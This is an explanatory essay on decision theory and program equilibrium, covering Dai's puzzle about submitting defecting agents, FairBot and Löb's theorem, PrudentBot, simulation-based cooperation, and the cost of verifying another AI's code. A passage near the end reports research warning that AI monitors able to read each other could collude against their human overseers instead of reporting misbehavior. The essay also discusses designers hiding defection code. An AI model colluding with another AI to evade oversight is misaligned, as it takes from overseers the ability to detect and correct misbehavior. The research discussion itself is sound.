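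Suppose the designer submits a CDT agent. Each TDT agent that Omega picks has an even chance of facing it. With the standard payoffs (Dai's were slightly different), the TDT agent expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, since the other TDT agent will make the same choice. So it cooperates, and if Omega picks the CDT agent, the CDT agent gets 5. If the designer had submitted a TDT agent, it would have got 3. Dai concluded that even a designer who follows TDT herself should submit a CDT agent.

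The defector is protected here because Omega's agents don't know when they are facing it, even though they have read its program and know exactly what it will do. So an AI that wants to use what it knows about a program must also find out whether its opponent is running that program.

Yudkowsky first defended TDT by arguing that it is meant for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, whereas Omega's agents respond to how the submitted AI reaches its decision. He also asked how two TDT agents ended up in the game if it always makes sense to submit a CDT agent.

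He also suggested that the TDT agents might refuse to be exploited, by resolving to defect whenever the designer submits a CDT agent. She would then get 1 from submitting a CDT agent and 3 from submitting a TDT agent, so she would submit the TDT agent. But carrying out this threat would leave Omega's agents with 1 instead of 1.5, and the designer could resolve to ignore the threat. Each side would like to commit first and make the other adapt. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first an open problem, and said that his theory was incomplete without an answer.

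He also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If there is only a small chance of playing against cardboard, TDT agents will keep cooperating and the cardboard will sometimes win, but it isn't smarter than they are. He was cautious about the comparison because cardboard that says to take only one box does better in Newcomb's Problem than a CDT agent. A designer who writes "D" on the cardboard because she expects TDT agents to tolerate it is also reasoning about how they will respond to her choice, and they can reason about her in turn.

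Yudkowsky granted that a small group might get away with defecting if its choices were unconnected to those of the large group and nobody could tell the two groups apart. But he doubted that anyone could join such a group on purpose. If many designers decide to become exceptions for the same reason, their decisions are correlated and they form a large group. This is a reason to doubt that secret defection would work if it became common among designers, but it doesn't rule out success for an occasional designer who really does think differently.

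### Later answers to the puzzle

Yudkowsky returned to the puzzle in 2016 in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In its tournament, 99 agents follow logical decision theory (LDT), his general term for TDT and its relatives, and one follows CDT. If each agent plays every other once for the standard payoffs, an LDT agent gets 3 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and 0 from the CDT agent, for a total of 294. The CDT agent gets 5 from each of the 99 LDT agents, for a total of 495.

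Yudkowsky argued that this result doesn't count in CDT's favor. An agent called LDT-Prime, which follows a slightly different algorithm and so no longer treats its choice as tied to those of the other LDT agents, would do as well as the CDT agent in the tournament and better in other problems like Newcomb's. This is a fair defense of LDT as a theory, but it makes the problem worse for designers, because LDT-Prime is very close to the AI that Dai threatened to build and exploits the others without having CDT's weaknesses in other problems.

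He also argued that the contest is unfair, because an LDT agent faces 98 opponents that mirror its choice and the CDT agent faces none. He illustrated this with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill, and a CDT agent laughs at it for refusing free money. The CDT agent thinks they both had the same opportunity, but the LDT agent thinks the bombing depended only on its own choice.

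A commenter on Arbital denied that the LDT agents lose at all. The commenter argued that cooperating is the best they can do, since each would get 99 instead of 294 if they all defected, and that they lose only if the aim is to outscore the CDT agent. Yudkowsky still conceded that the tournament seems like a natural or realistic situation where a CDT agent does better. He thought the orphanage example alone was enough to refute the claim that LDT wins in every fair problem where CDT wins, and in others too.

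Dai still considered the puzzle unsolved in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a list of problems for updateless decision theory (UDT), which he had proposed. A CDT agent surrounded by UDT agents has good reason not to become one of them. Dai thought this removed a major argument for UDT and was no longer sure the theory was on the right track.

One reader replied that you always have an advantage if others think their choices are tied to yours and you know they aren't, just as you do if you know you can cheat and everyone else thinks they can't. Another called the CDT agent's advantage a successful trick. Dai objected that nobody is tricked, because everyone knows the population includes a CDT agent and is exactly as unsure as they should be about whether they are facing it.

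Other readers thought the advantage might come from being rare rather than from following CDT. Suppose every agent follows UDT, but 99% are in blue rooms and 1% are in red rooms. Those in red rooms might reason that they can safely defect because the majority will cooperate anyway. But one reader pointed out that rarity helps only defectors, such as a few CDT agents among UDT agents. UDT agents gain nothing from being rare among CDT agents. So where agents can't see each other's decision theories, selection favors defection.

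It's also unclear how similar two UDT agents' code must be for them to cooperate, and separate designers would almost certainly write different code. One reader suggested that a single UDT agent with slightly different code might defect against the rest. Dai said the general hope was that even large differences in code wouldn't matter. Otherwise, he said, the claim that UDT agents cooperate would be false or of little practical use, since there is no reason to expect them all to have the same code.

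Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, offered the most detailed answer. She is developing a theory of agents that haggle. Each agent starts by demanding the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demand, until some group of agents finds payoffs it can guarantee its members. In Dai's three-player game, three identical hagglers all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all of them may defect. A CDT agent could therefore become a haggler without losing its advantage, as long as it lowered its demands slowly.

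Kosoy corrected some of her claims during the discussion and described the work as half-baked. Dai found her account of the three-player game plausible but wanted to see whether the mathematics would work out. Even if it does, it may not reassure anyone worried about secret defectors, because a designer who would have added an exception could build a very slow haggler instead. If several designers did so, their AIs could end up defecting against one another.

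Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, studies when an AI has no motive to rewrite itself. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT. Results like these could help a designer build an AI that won't later add an exception of its own. But they don't give her a reason to leave the exception out when she first writes the code, if she expects nobody will be able to find it.

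## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

A designer can hide an exception for the one-shot dilemma only if the other side can't read her AI's code. Suppose each AI receives the other's complete code before it chooses, and both somehow know the code is genuine. They still play only once, for the standard payoffs, and may share no values.

### The program game

In what game theorists call a program game, each designer submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The designers then get the payoffs for the two programs' moves. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither designer could gain by changing only their own program.

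Defecting is still the dominant move. But the designers choose programs, and B's program can respond to a change in A's, so even a designer who follows CDT may have a reason not to submit a program that defects.

In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both would be better off if both opened it than if neither did, but each would rather use the other's space and keep their own closed. He traces the solution to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

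Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) all published the same solution before Tennenholtz, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). All four used essentially the same program.

### Cooperating only with copies

That program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It needs a copy of its own code to make the comparison, but programmers have long known how to write programs that can produce one.

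Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both designers submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 3. If one designer switches to any other program, the texts differ, the other designer's CliqueBot defects and the designer who switched gets at most 1. Neither designer therefore has a reason to switch.

This works only if the two texts match exactly. If both designers write CliqueBot but one types an extra space, both programs defect and each designer gets 1, even though both designers wanted to cooperate and wrote programs that do the same thing. Oesterheld, who studies these programs at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that rewording has the same effect. A program that says "if the two programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate" won't cooperate with one that states the condition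 the other way round. Adding a comment also prevents cooperation, as does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python.

Two designers who can talk beforehand could agree to use the same code. That is much harder for designers who work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that do far more than play this game. A designer could give her program a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of every one in advance.

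Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Filan took part in a tournament where many entrants' programs looked for a string of characters meant to signal "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. To find out what its opponent will do, a program has to examine what the opponent's code does.

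### Why simulation alone never ends

The obvious way for A's program to find out what B's program will do is to run it, with A's own code as the input. A's program then copies the move that B's program outputs. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects.

Simulating the other program fails when both programs do it. To find B's move, A's program runs B's program, which runs A's program to find A's move, which runs B's program again. Each run must wait for another to finish, so neither program ever returns a move. The two main repairs are to replace simulation with a search for a proof, or to give every run a small chance of stopping.

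### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in a fixed formal system, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because programs and proofs can both be encoded as numbers.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the other program cooperates too, so nobody can exploit it as long as PA proves only true statements. A designer who plays against FairBot can therefore never get 5, and the best she can do is cooperate and get 3.

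Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches for a proof should fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question of what two FairBots do, himself included, gave the wrong answer at first. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate, in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

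Write □X for the statement that X has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves "□X implies X", then PA proves X.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the seemingly harmless claim "if this statement has a proof in PA, then it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. For example, if PA could prove that claim about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, it would also prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true. So PA can't in general prove that its own proofs are reliable.

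Suppose two FairBots are written separately. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has five steps.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. Similarly, □B implies A. PA can prove both of these facts by following what the code does.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
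3. Putting these together, PA proves that □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as X. So PA proves "A and B".
5. Since the proof exists, both searches find what they are looking for, and both programs cooperate.

The argument depends mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof shows why the apparently circular reasoning works. Suppose PA proves that □X implies X. Using Gödel's methods, one can construct a self-referring sentence S meaning "If S has a proof, then X." If S has a proof, PA can also prove that S has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining that with S gives a proof of X, and by assumption X then holds. So if S has a proof, then X. This is S itself, so S has now been proved, and X follows. Because S refers to itself, neither FairBot has to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning.

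Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the two programs' instructions. They cooperate instead because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation, never for a proof that both will defect, and defects only if it doesn't find one. Finding a proof that both will cooperate therefore causes them to cooperate.

Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate when their code differs. The proof relies on what the programs do, so extra spaces, different wording and different programming languages don't matter. The two FairBots can even use different formal systems, provided that the systems share enough logic for the proof to work.

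### Searching within a limit

The FairBot described so far can't be run, because it may have to search infinitely many proofs before concluding that none exists. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to L characters and defects if it finds nothing. When L is too small for any relevant proof, two of these programs defect against each other. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once L is large enough.

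His result applies to any two programs, identical or not, that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, as long as the proof length each one allows grows sufficiently with the length of the other's code. The two programs can have different limits on proof length if both limits are large enough.

Nobody has shown how large the limit L has to be in practice. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak formal system, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. A program also needs time to find the proof, and if it tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, that time grows exponentially with the proof's length.

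However, the theorem holds regardless of the order in which the programs search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they happened to try the right proof first. They conjecture that two FairBots using existing proof-finding software could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave it to others to test this.

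Critch and colleagues also argue that the result doesn't depend on strict logic. Consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. They think agents don't need formal proofs at all, but must be able to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how they derived those beliefs and how much effort it took. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. That may be right, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them that it will cooperate.

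### When being readable causes defection

A program more lenient than FairBot would cooperate unless it could prove that the other program was going to defect. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It never exploits another program, since it defects only against programs that defect against it.

Yet two CUPODs with large enough limits defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. Löb's theorem applies as before, but with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so PA proves that they will. Each program finds the proof and defects. CUPOD also does badly when its limit is too small. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because even a proof of that obvious fact is longer than 10 characters.

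When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, about 95% predicted that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. The same reasoning would lead people to expect two CUPODs to cooperate. Both predictions are wrong, because two FairBots cooperate and two CUPODs defect.

In 2022, nobody had proved what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD, but Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for a particular formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and in their system the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates if and only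 if CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot defects. If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the standard payoffs, FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

Another of these programs, which is even harder to predict, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other. Critch and colleagues thought that it would at least cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues refuted this too. Since its opponent never defects, the statement "if I cooperate, it will defect" is true only if the program doesn't cooperate. Proving that statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The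 condition, which the program's designer meant as protection against exploitation, therefore makes it defect against an opponent that always cooperates.

Critch and colleagues think human institutions could behave in similar ways. Two companies might each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. If inspectors from each company examine the other and publish what they find, a signed statement that both will cooperate could be enough to make them do so, without a contract to enforce it. But companies that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection may stop once they open their records. Making an AI's code readable could likewise help or hurt cooperation, depending on what the AI does when it can't prove what the other will do.

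### Exploiting programs that cooperate with everyone

Another shortcoming of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in the 1980s that a player has to cope with opponents who reason differently from himself, and that rational behavior includes the ability to take advantage of bad play. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compared a player who lacks this ability to a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. Binmore considered games between programs that exchange their code, but he still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

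The objection is strong against Hofstadter's symmetry argument, which applies only when everyone reasons alike. It also has some force against CliqueBot, which defects against every opponent except its own copies. Opponents who reason differently can't exploit FairBot, but FairBot doesn't take advantage of their mistakes.

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test because it always cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 5. FairBot and other copies of PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot and its opponent both cooperate.

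The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system than PA. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so for this proof PrudentBot adds the assumption that PA is consistent. If it used plain PA for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

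So, contrary to Binmore, a program can exploit bad play and still cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. PrudentBot gives up nothing by cooperating with another PrudentBot, because no program can get a payoff of 5 against it. According to the dominance argument, A would gain by defecting if B's move stayed the same, but no change to A's program would make A defect while B still cooperates.

Critch and colleagues note that PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot could help cooperation in a large population. DefectBots depend on exploiting programs that cooperate with everyone, so if PrudentBots drive those programs out, DefectBots may struggle to survive.

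It isn't known whether PrudentBot can work with proofs of limited length. Its second test often requires a proof that another program's search will fail, and Duclaux and colleagues explain why such a proof may have to be longer than any the search covers. Suppose that whenever a search through proofs of at most L characters failed, some proof within that limit showed what the program would do as a result. Now consider a program that searches for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proof would be false, so the search must fail and the program must defect. But by assumption, a proof of at most L characters shows that it defects, and the search would have found it, so the assumption must be wrong.

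FairBot has a related difficulty in that it may defect against a program that was going to cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except a CUPOD, which it recognizes by searching for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to the CUPOD's. The program cooperates with FairBot only because that search fails. Whether FairBot can find a short enough proof that the program will cooperate depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

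### Running the other program with a chance of stopping

The second repair keeps simulation but makes sure that it ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that has only two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program on this program's code and copy its move.

A program called ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of them meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on until one run cooperates immediately. The expected number of runs for each player, including the first, is 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. The last run always returns "cooperate", and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate with certainty.

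Lowering ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. DefectBot gets 5 when ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 4ε.

| ε | Expected number of nested runs | Payoff to DefectBot | Payoff to ε-grounded FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

DefectBot would get more than 3 only if ε were above 1/2. But a designer can also submit a program that defects only some of the time, with probability d. Every program she could submit has some value of d against this opponent.

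The ε-grounded FairBot defects only if it runs her program, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and that run returns "defect", which happens with probability d. So it defects with probability (1 − ε)d. The simulated run makes its own random choice, separate from the one her program makes in the real game. If the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, she can expect 3 + 2d. If it defects, she can expect d. Her expected payoff is therefore

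(3 + 2d) − (1 − ε)d(3 + d) = 3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

When ε is at most 1/3, neither amount subtracted from 3 is ever negative, so she can't gain by defecting. When ε is above 1/3, she gains by defecting occasionally. For example, if ε is 0.4 and she defects 10% of the time, she gets 3.014. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium with the standard payoffs only if ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld's 2022 paper gives a limit of 2/3 because its payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 rather than 5.

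Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, because both start by cooperating and then copy the other player. Both also need a chance of at least 2/3 that there will be another round or, for the program, another run (1 − ε). A player who defects gains 2 at once but risks losing 3, so the loss must be likely enough to outweigh the gain. The nested runs deter defection as repeated rounds would, although the real game is played only once.

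### Which programs cooperate with each other

Designers who want their programs to cooperate may choose different methods, so a method that works only with itself is much less useful. In a 2022 paper, Oesterheld studied how programs that use different methods play against each other. The programs were FairBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. With suitable settings, every pair of these programs cooperates, and every pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

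FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot show why programs that use such different methods can cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate too, because it either cooperates without checking FairBot's move or copies that move. So a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs therefore cooperate.

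PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot. The original PrudentBot requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then defects 90% of the time.

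Oesterheld finds these results reassuring, and they do show that players don't have to agree on exactly the same code. But the list contains only programs that researchers designed to cooperate, and the proofs mostly ignore limits on computation. Researchers call these programs "robust", but Oesterheld concedes in the interview with Filan that the word has no formal definition. It's unclear, for example, how harshly a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

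Simulation also becomes harder with more than two players. If each of three programs runs both of the others, every run that doesn't stop starts two more. The expected number of runs is then finite only if ε is above 1/2, which leaves the programs far more exposed to defectors. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that programs with access to the same random numbers can all stop at the same depth, which keeps the number of runs manageable. Without them, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that comparing texts can.

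### Why readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation

The range of equilibria is very wide when programs can compare texts. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others can't push them below. In the one-shot dilemma it is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that much. Tennenholtz proved that if the players can reach a pair of average payoffs by each choosing how often to cooperate, and neither payoff is below this minimum, then some program equilibrium produces that pair. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, by analogy with older results about repeated games.

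For example, A could always cooperate while B defects half the time. Both designers submit the same program, which defects if the other program's text is different. If the texts match, it cooperates when playing as A and flips a coin when playing as B. A averages only 1.5 this way, but if she submits anything else, B's program defects and she gets at most 1. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the designers will choose, and if they prefer different ones, they have to bargain.

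Readable code lets designers cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If B submits DefectBot, no program gets A more than 1, so A may as well submit DefectBot too. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pair of fixed moves that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code.

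A designer who fears facing DefectBot loses nothing by submitting FairBot rather than DefectBot, since both get 1 against it. This is a good reason to prefer FairBot, but it isn't conclusive, because someone could submit a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everything else. Against that program, DefectBot would get 5 and FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles of this kind to calling any one program the best.

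Critch and colleagues offer another reason to expect something better than mutual defection. For players to settle on a Nash equilibrium in a game they play only once, each needs some way to know what the other will do. Players who can learn that much about each other can often use the same openness to show that they will cooperate if the other does. The argument is persuasive for designers who talk to each other and can inspect each other's work. It is weaker in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in most games, because a player can see that defection dominates without knowing anything about the other.

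Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD, and let each program's share of the population grow when it earned more than average. Their payoffs differed slightly from the standard ones. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and mutual defection. Every simulated population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. FairBot was the only program in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

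This favors cooperation, but the result depends on which programs the researchers included. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The result also depends on the unsolved problem about failed searches, which affects the outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, the share of populations reaching full cooperation was 95.9%. The researchers checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to guard against mistakes in such intricate arguments. AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code.

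They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about which of the eight it faces, to 1, where it can identify its opponent with certainty. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of no more than 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

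Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning. Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on one AI to check another's work and report bad behavior. If each AI gains by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reported, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means colluding against their human overseers. More transparency between AIs would then make oversight less reliable. Levine similarly warns that AIs able to read each other could collude in ways humans can't detect.

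Reading a program's code doesn't help if its designer can always replace it with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move she likes. The opponent's response then can't depend on what the program really does, so the designer can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both designers can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria in fixed programs are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the one-shot dilemma means mutual defection. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore can't cooperate with an AI like the one Dai imagined, whose designer can show the other side one program and run another.

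## When checking the other AI is worth its cost

If a designer can show one program and run another, being able to read the code doesn't help. An AI that wants to cooperate safely then needs evidence that the program it has read is the one it is playing against, and getting that evidence takes time, computing power or materials. In an April 2009 post, Dai asked when the evidence would be worth the resources.

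### Why a promise to cooperate is not enough

Yudkowsky said that in the final round of a game with the paperclip maximizer, he would cooperate if and only if he expected the maximizer to cooperate if and only if he did. The maximizer gets the most if Yudkowsky wrongly expects this, so it will claim to be a conditional cooperator whether or not it is one, and its claim is not evidence. The maximizer has no reason to take Yudkowsky's word either. Dai concluded that cooperation isn't possible if finding out the truth costs more than cooperation would gain.

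Newcomb's Problem and the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma both leave out the cost of checking the other player, but in opposite ways. Newcomb's Problem stipulates that Omega sees through any deception. The textbook dilemma assumes that the players can't convince each other that their choices are linked, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost. Dai thought this assumption was probably false for some kinds of agents when they had enough to gain. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that Omega also isn't a strategic player. It always predicts and always responds in the same way, whereas an AI has to decide whether a prediction is worth the cost.

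Dai could offer only Freeman's method, in which an AI builds its replacement jointly with the other side. He thought this would take so many resources that even superintelligent AIs might be unable to cooperate in a one-shot game unless the stakes were high, and he asked readers for a method that needed fewer. One suggested that if an AI faithfully reflects its creators' values, the other side could simulate those creators a few million times as they discussed the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another objected that this replaces one problem with two, because the other side must learn what the creators value and whether the AI reflects it. The first reader conceded that each side would still have to verify what the other had told it about its origins. An AI that would fake its code would presumably fake its history too, so simulating the creators doesn't avoid the work of verification.

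### A model with a cost and an error rate

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Two AIs play once for the standard payoffs. Each can give up k units of payoff to check what the other's program will do.

Suppose both AIs commit to checking each other and cooperate only with a program that passes. Two conditional cooperators then get 3 − k each, where k is the payoff each loses by checking. Without checks, they would both defect and get 1 each. Checking is therefore worthwhile if k is below 2, the amount each player gains when both cooperate instead of defecting.

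This condition has to hold for each player separately. In Yudkowsky's example of the fatal disease, mutual cooperation saves a billion more people than mutual defection but gets the maximizer only one more paperclip. Almost any check would be worthwhile for the humans, but the maximizer wouldn't spend more than a paperclip's worth of resources on one, so the humans might have to provide the resources for both checks.

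Checks can also fail. Let f be the probability that a program that will defect passes with a forged proof. It gets 5 if it passes and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4f. An honest program gets 3. If both pay k for their own checks, the cost cancels out and cheating pays when

1 + 4f > 3,

so f must stay below 1/2. A check that misses four cheats in ten is therefore still good enough to deter cheating, because a cheat that fails the check loses the benefit of cooperation.

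The limit is stricter if a cheat can skip its own check without anyone noticing. The check is no use to a cheat, which will defect whatever it learns. Cheating then has the higher payoff when 1 + 4f > 3 − k. If k is 1, f has to be below 1/4 to deter cheating.

Some designers may cheat even when it doesn't benefit them, like the stubborn designer Dai imagined. If a share c of potential partners are such cheats, an AI that checks has an expected payoff of 3(1 − c) + c(1 − f) − k. If 10% are cheats and f is 0.2, this is 2.78 − k, so checking is worthwhile if k is below 1.78. Hidden defectors did much more damage when nobody could check.

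In Newcomb's Problem, k and f are both 0, and in the textbook dilemma, k is above 2 or f is 1. Dai's question is about the cases in between, and an AI can't always lower f by putting more into checking. Suppose A tests B's program on a set of inputs. Duclaux and colleagues note that B's designer can change how the program behaves on any input outside the set without A detecting it. Such tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. If it can, f is 1 however many tests A runs.

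### When the other side cannot see whether a check takes place

An AI that has promised to check has a reason to break the promise. If B is sure to be honest because A always checks, A can save k by not checking.

Suppose B can read A's program and knows that A will cooperate unless a check shows that B will defect. A decides in private whether to spend resources on a check in this game. If A always checked, B would never defect and the checks would be wasted, but if A never checked, B would always defect. In equilibrium, A therefore randomizes whether to check, and B randomizes whether to defect.

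Let x be the probability that A checks. B gets 3 by cooperating. Cheating gets B 1 if A checks and 5 if A doesn't, which averages x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 4x. B is indifferent between cooperating and cheating when 5 − 4x = 3, so x = 1/2.

Let y be the probability that B cheats. If A checks, it gets 3 from an honest B and 1 from a cheating B, minus the cost k, for an expected payoff of 3(1 − y) + y − k. If A trusts B without checking, it expects 3(1 − y). These are equal when y = k. So A checks half the time, and B cheats with probability k.

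A's expected payoff is 3 − 3k, and B's is 3. But A can always get 1 by openly running a program that defects. A prefers this when 3 − 3k is less than 1, so cooperation fails when k is greater than 2/3.

| k | How often A checks | How often B cheats | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 2.1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Never | Always | 1 | 1 |

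A higher cost of checking, k, makes B cheat more often but doesn't change how often A checks. A has to check at the rate that leaves B indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and that rate doesn't depend on k because k doesn't affect B's payoffs. A bears the whole cost, and B loses nothing until the arrangement breaks down.

The limit on k is only a third of what it was with committed checking, because a check that B can't see only raises A's payoff from 0 to 1 when B cheats and doesn't make B more honest.

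A would do much better if it could prove how often it checks. If B knew that A was bound to check slightly more than half the time, B would lose more than it gained by cheating, so it would always cooperate. A would then get about 3 − k/2, which is better than mutual defection for any k below 4. A therefore gives up less of its payoff by checking at random at a known rate than by checking every time. But B would have to verify that A wasn't skipping any checks, which would take resources too.

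### Higher stakes and repeated use

Dai expected high stakes to help, and in this model they do. If every payoff is s times as large, the limit on k rises to 2s with committed checking and to 2s/3 with private checking. High stakes can therefore justify a check that uses more resources, but the limit on f remains 1/2, so the check must still be as reliable as before. High stakes also give a cheat more reason to work on a good forgery.

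Games with similar stakes can have very different limits. In Lewis's game with $1,000 and $1 million, mutual cooperation gains each player $999,000, so a committed check can be worth up to that much. Cheating gains so little that f could be as high as 99.9%. But a private check is worth at most $999, because a player whose partner cheats ends up only $1,000 worse off than under mutual defection.

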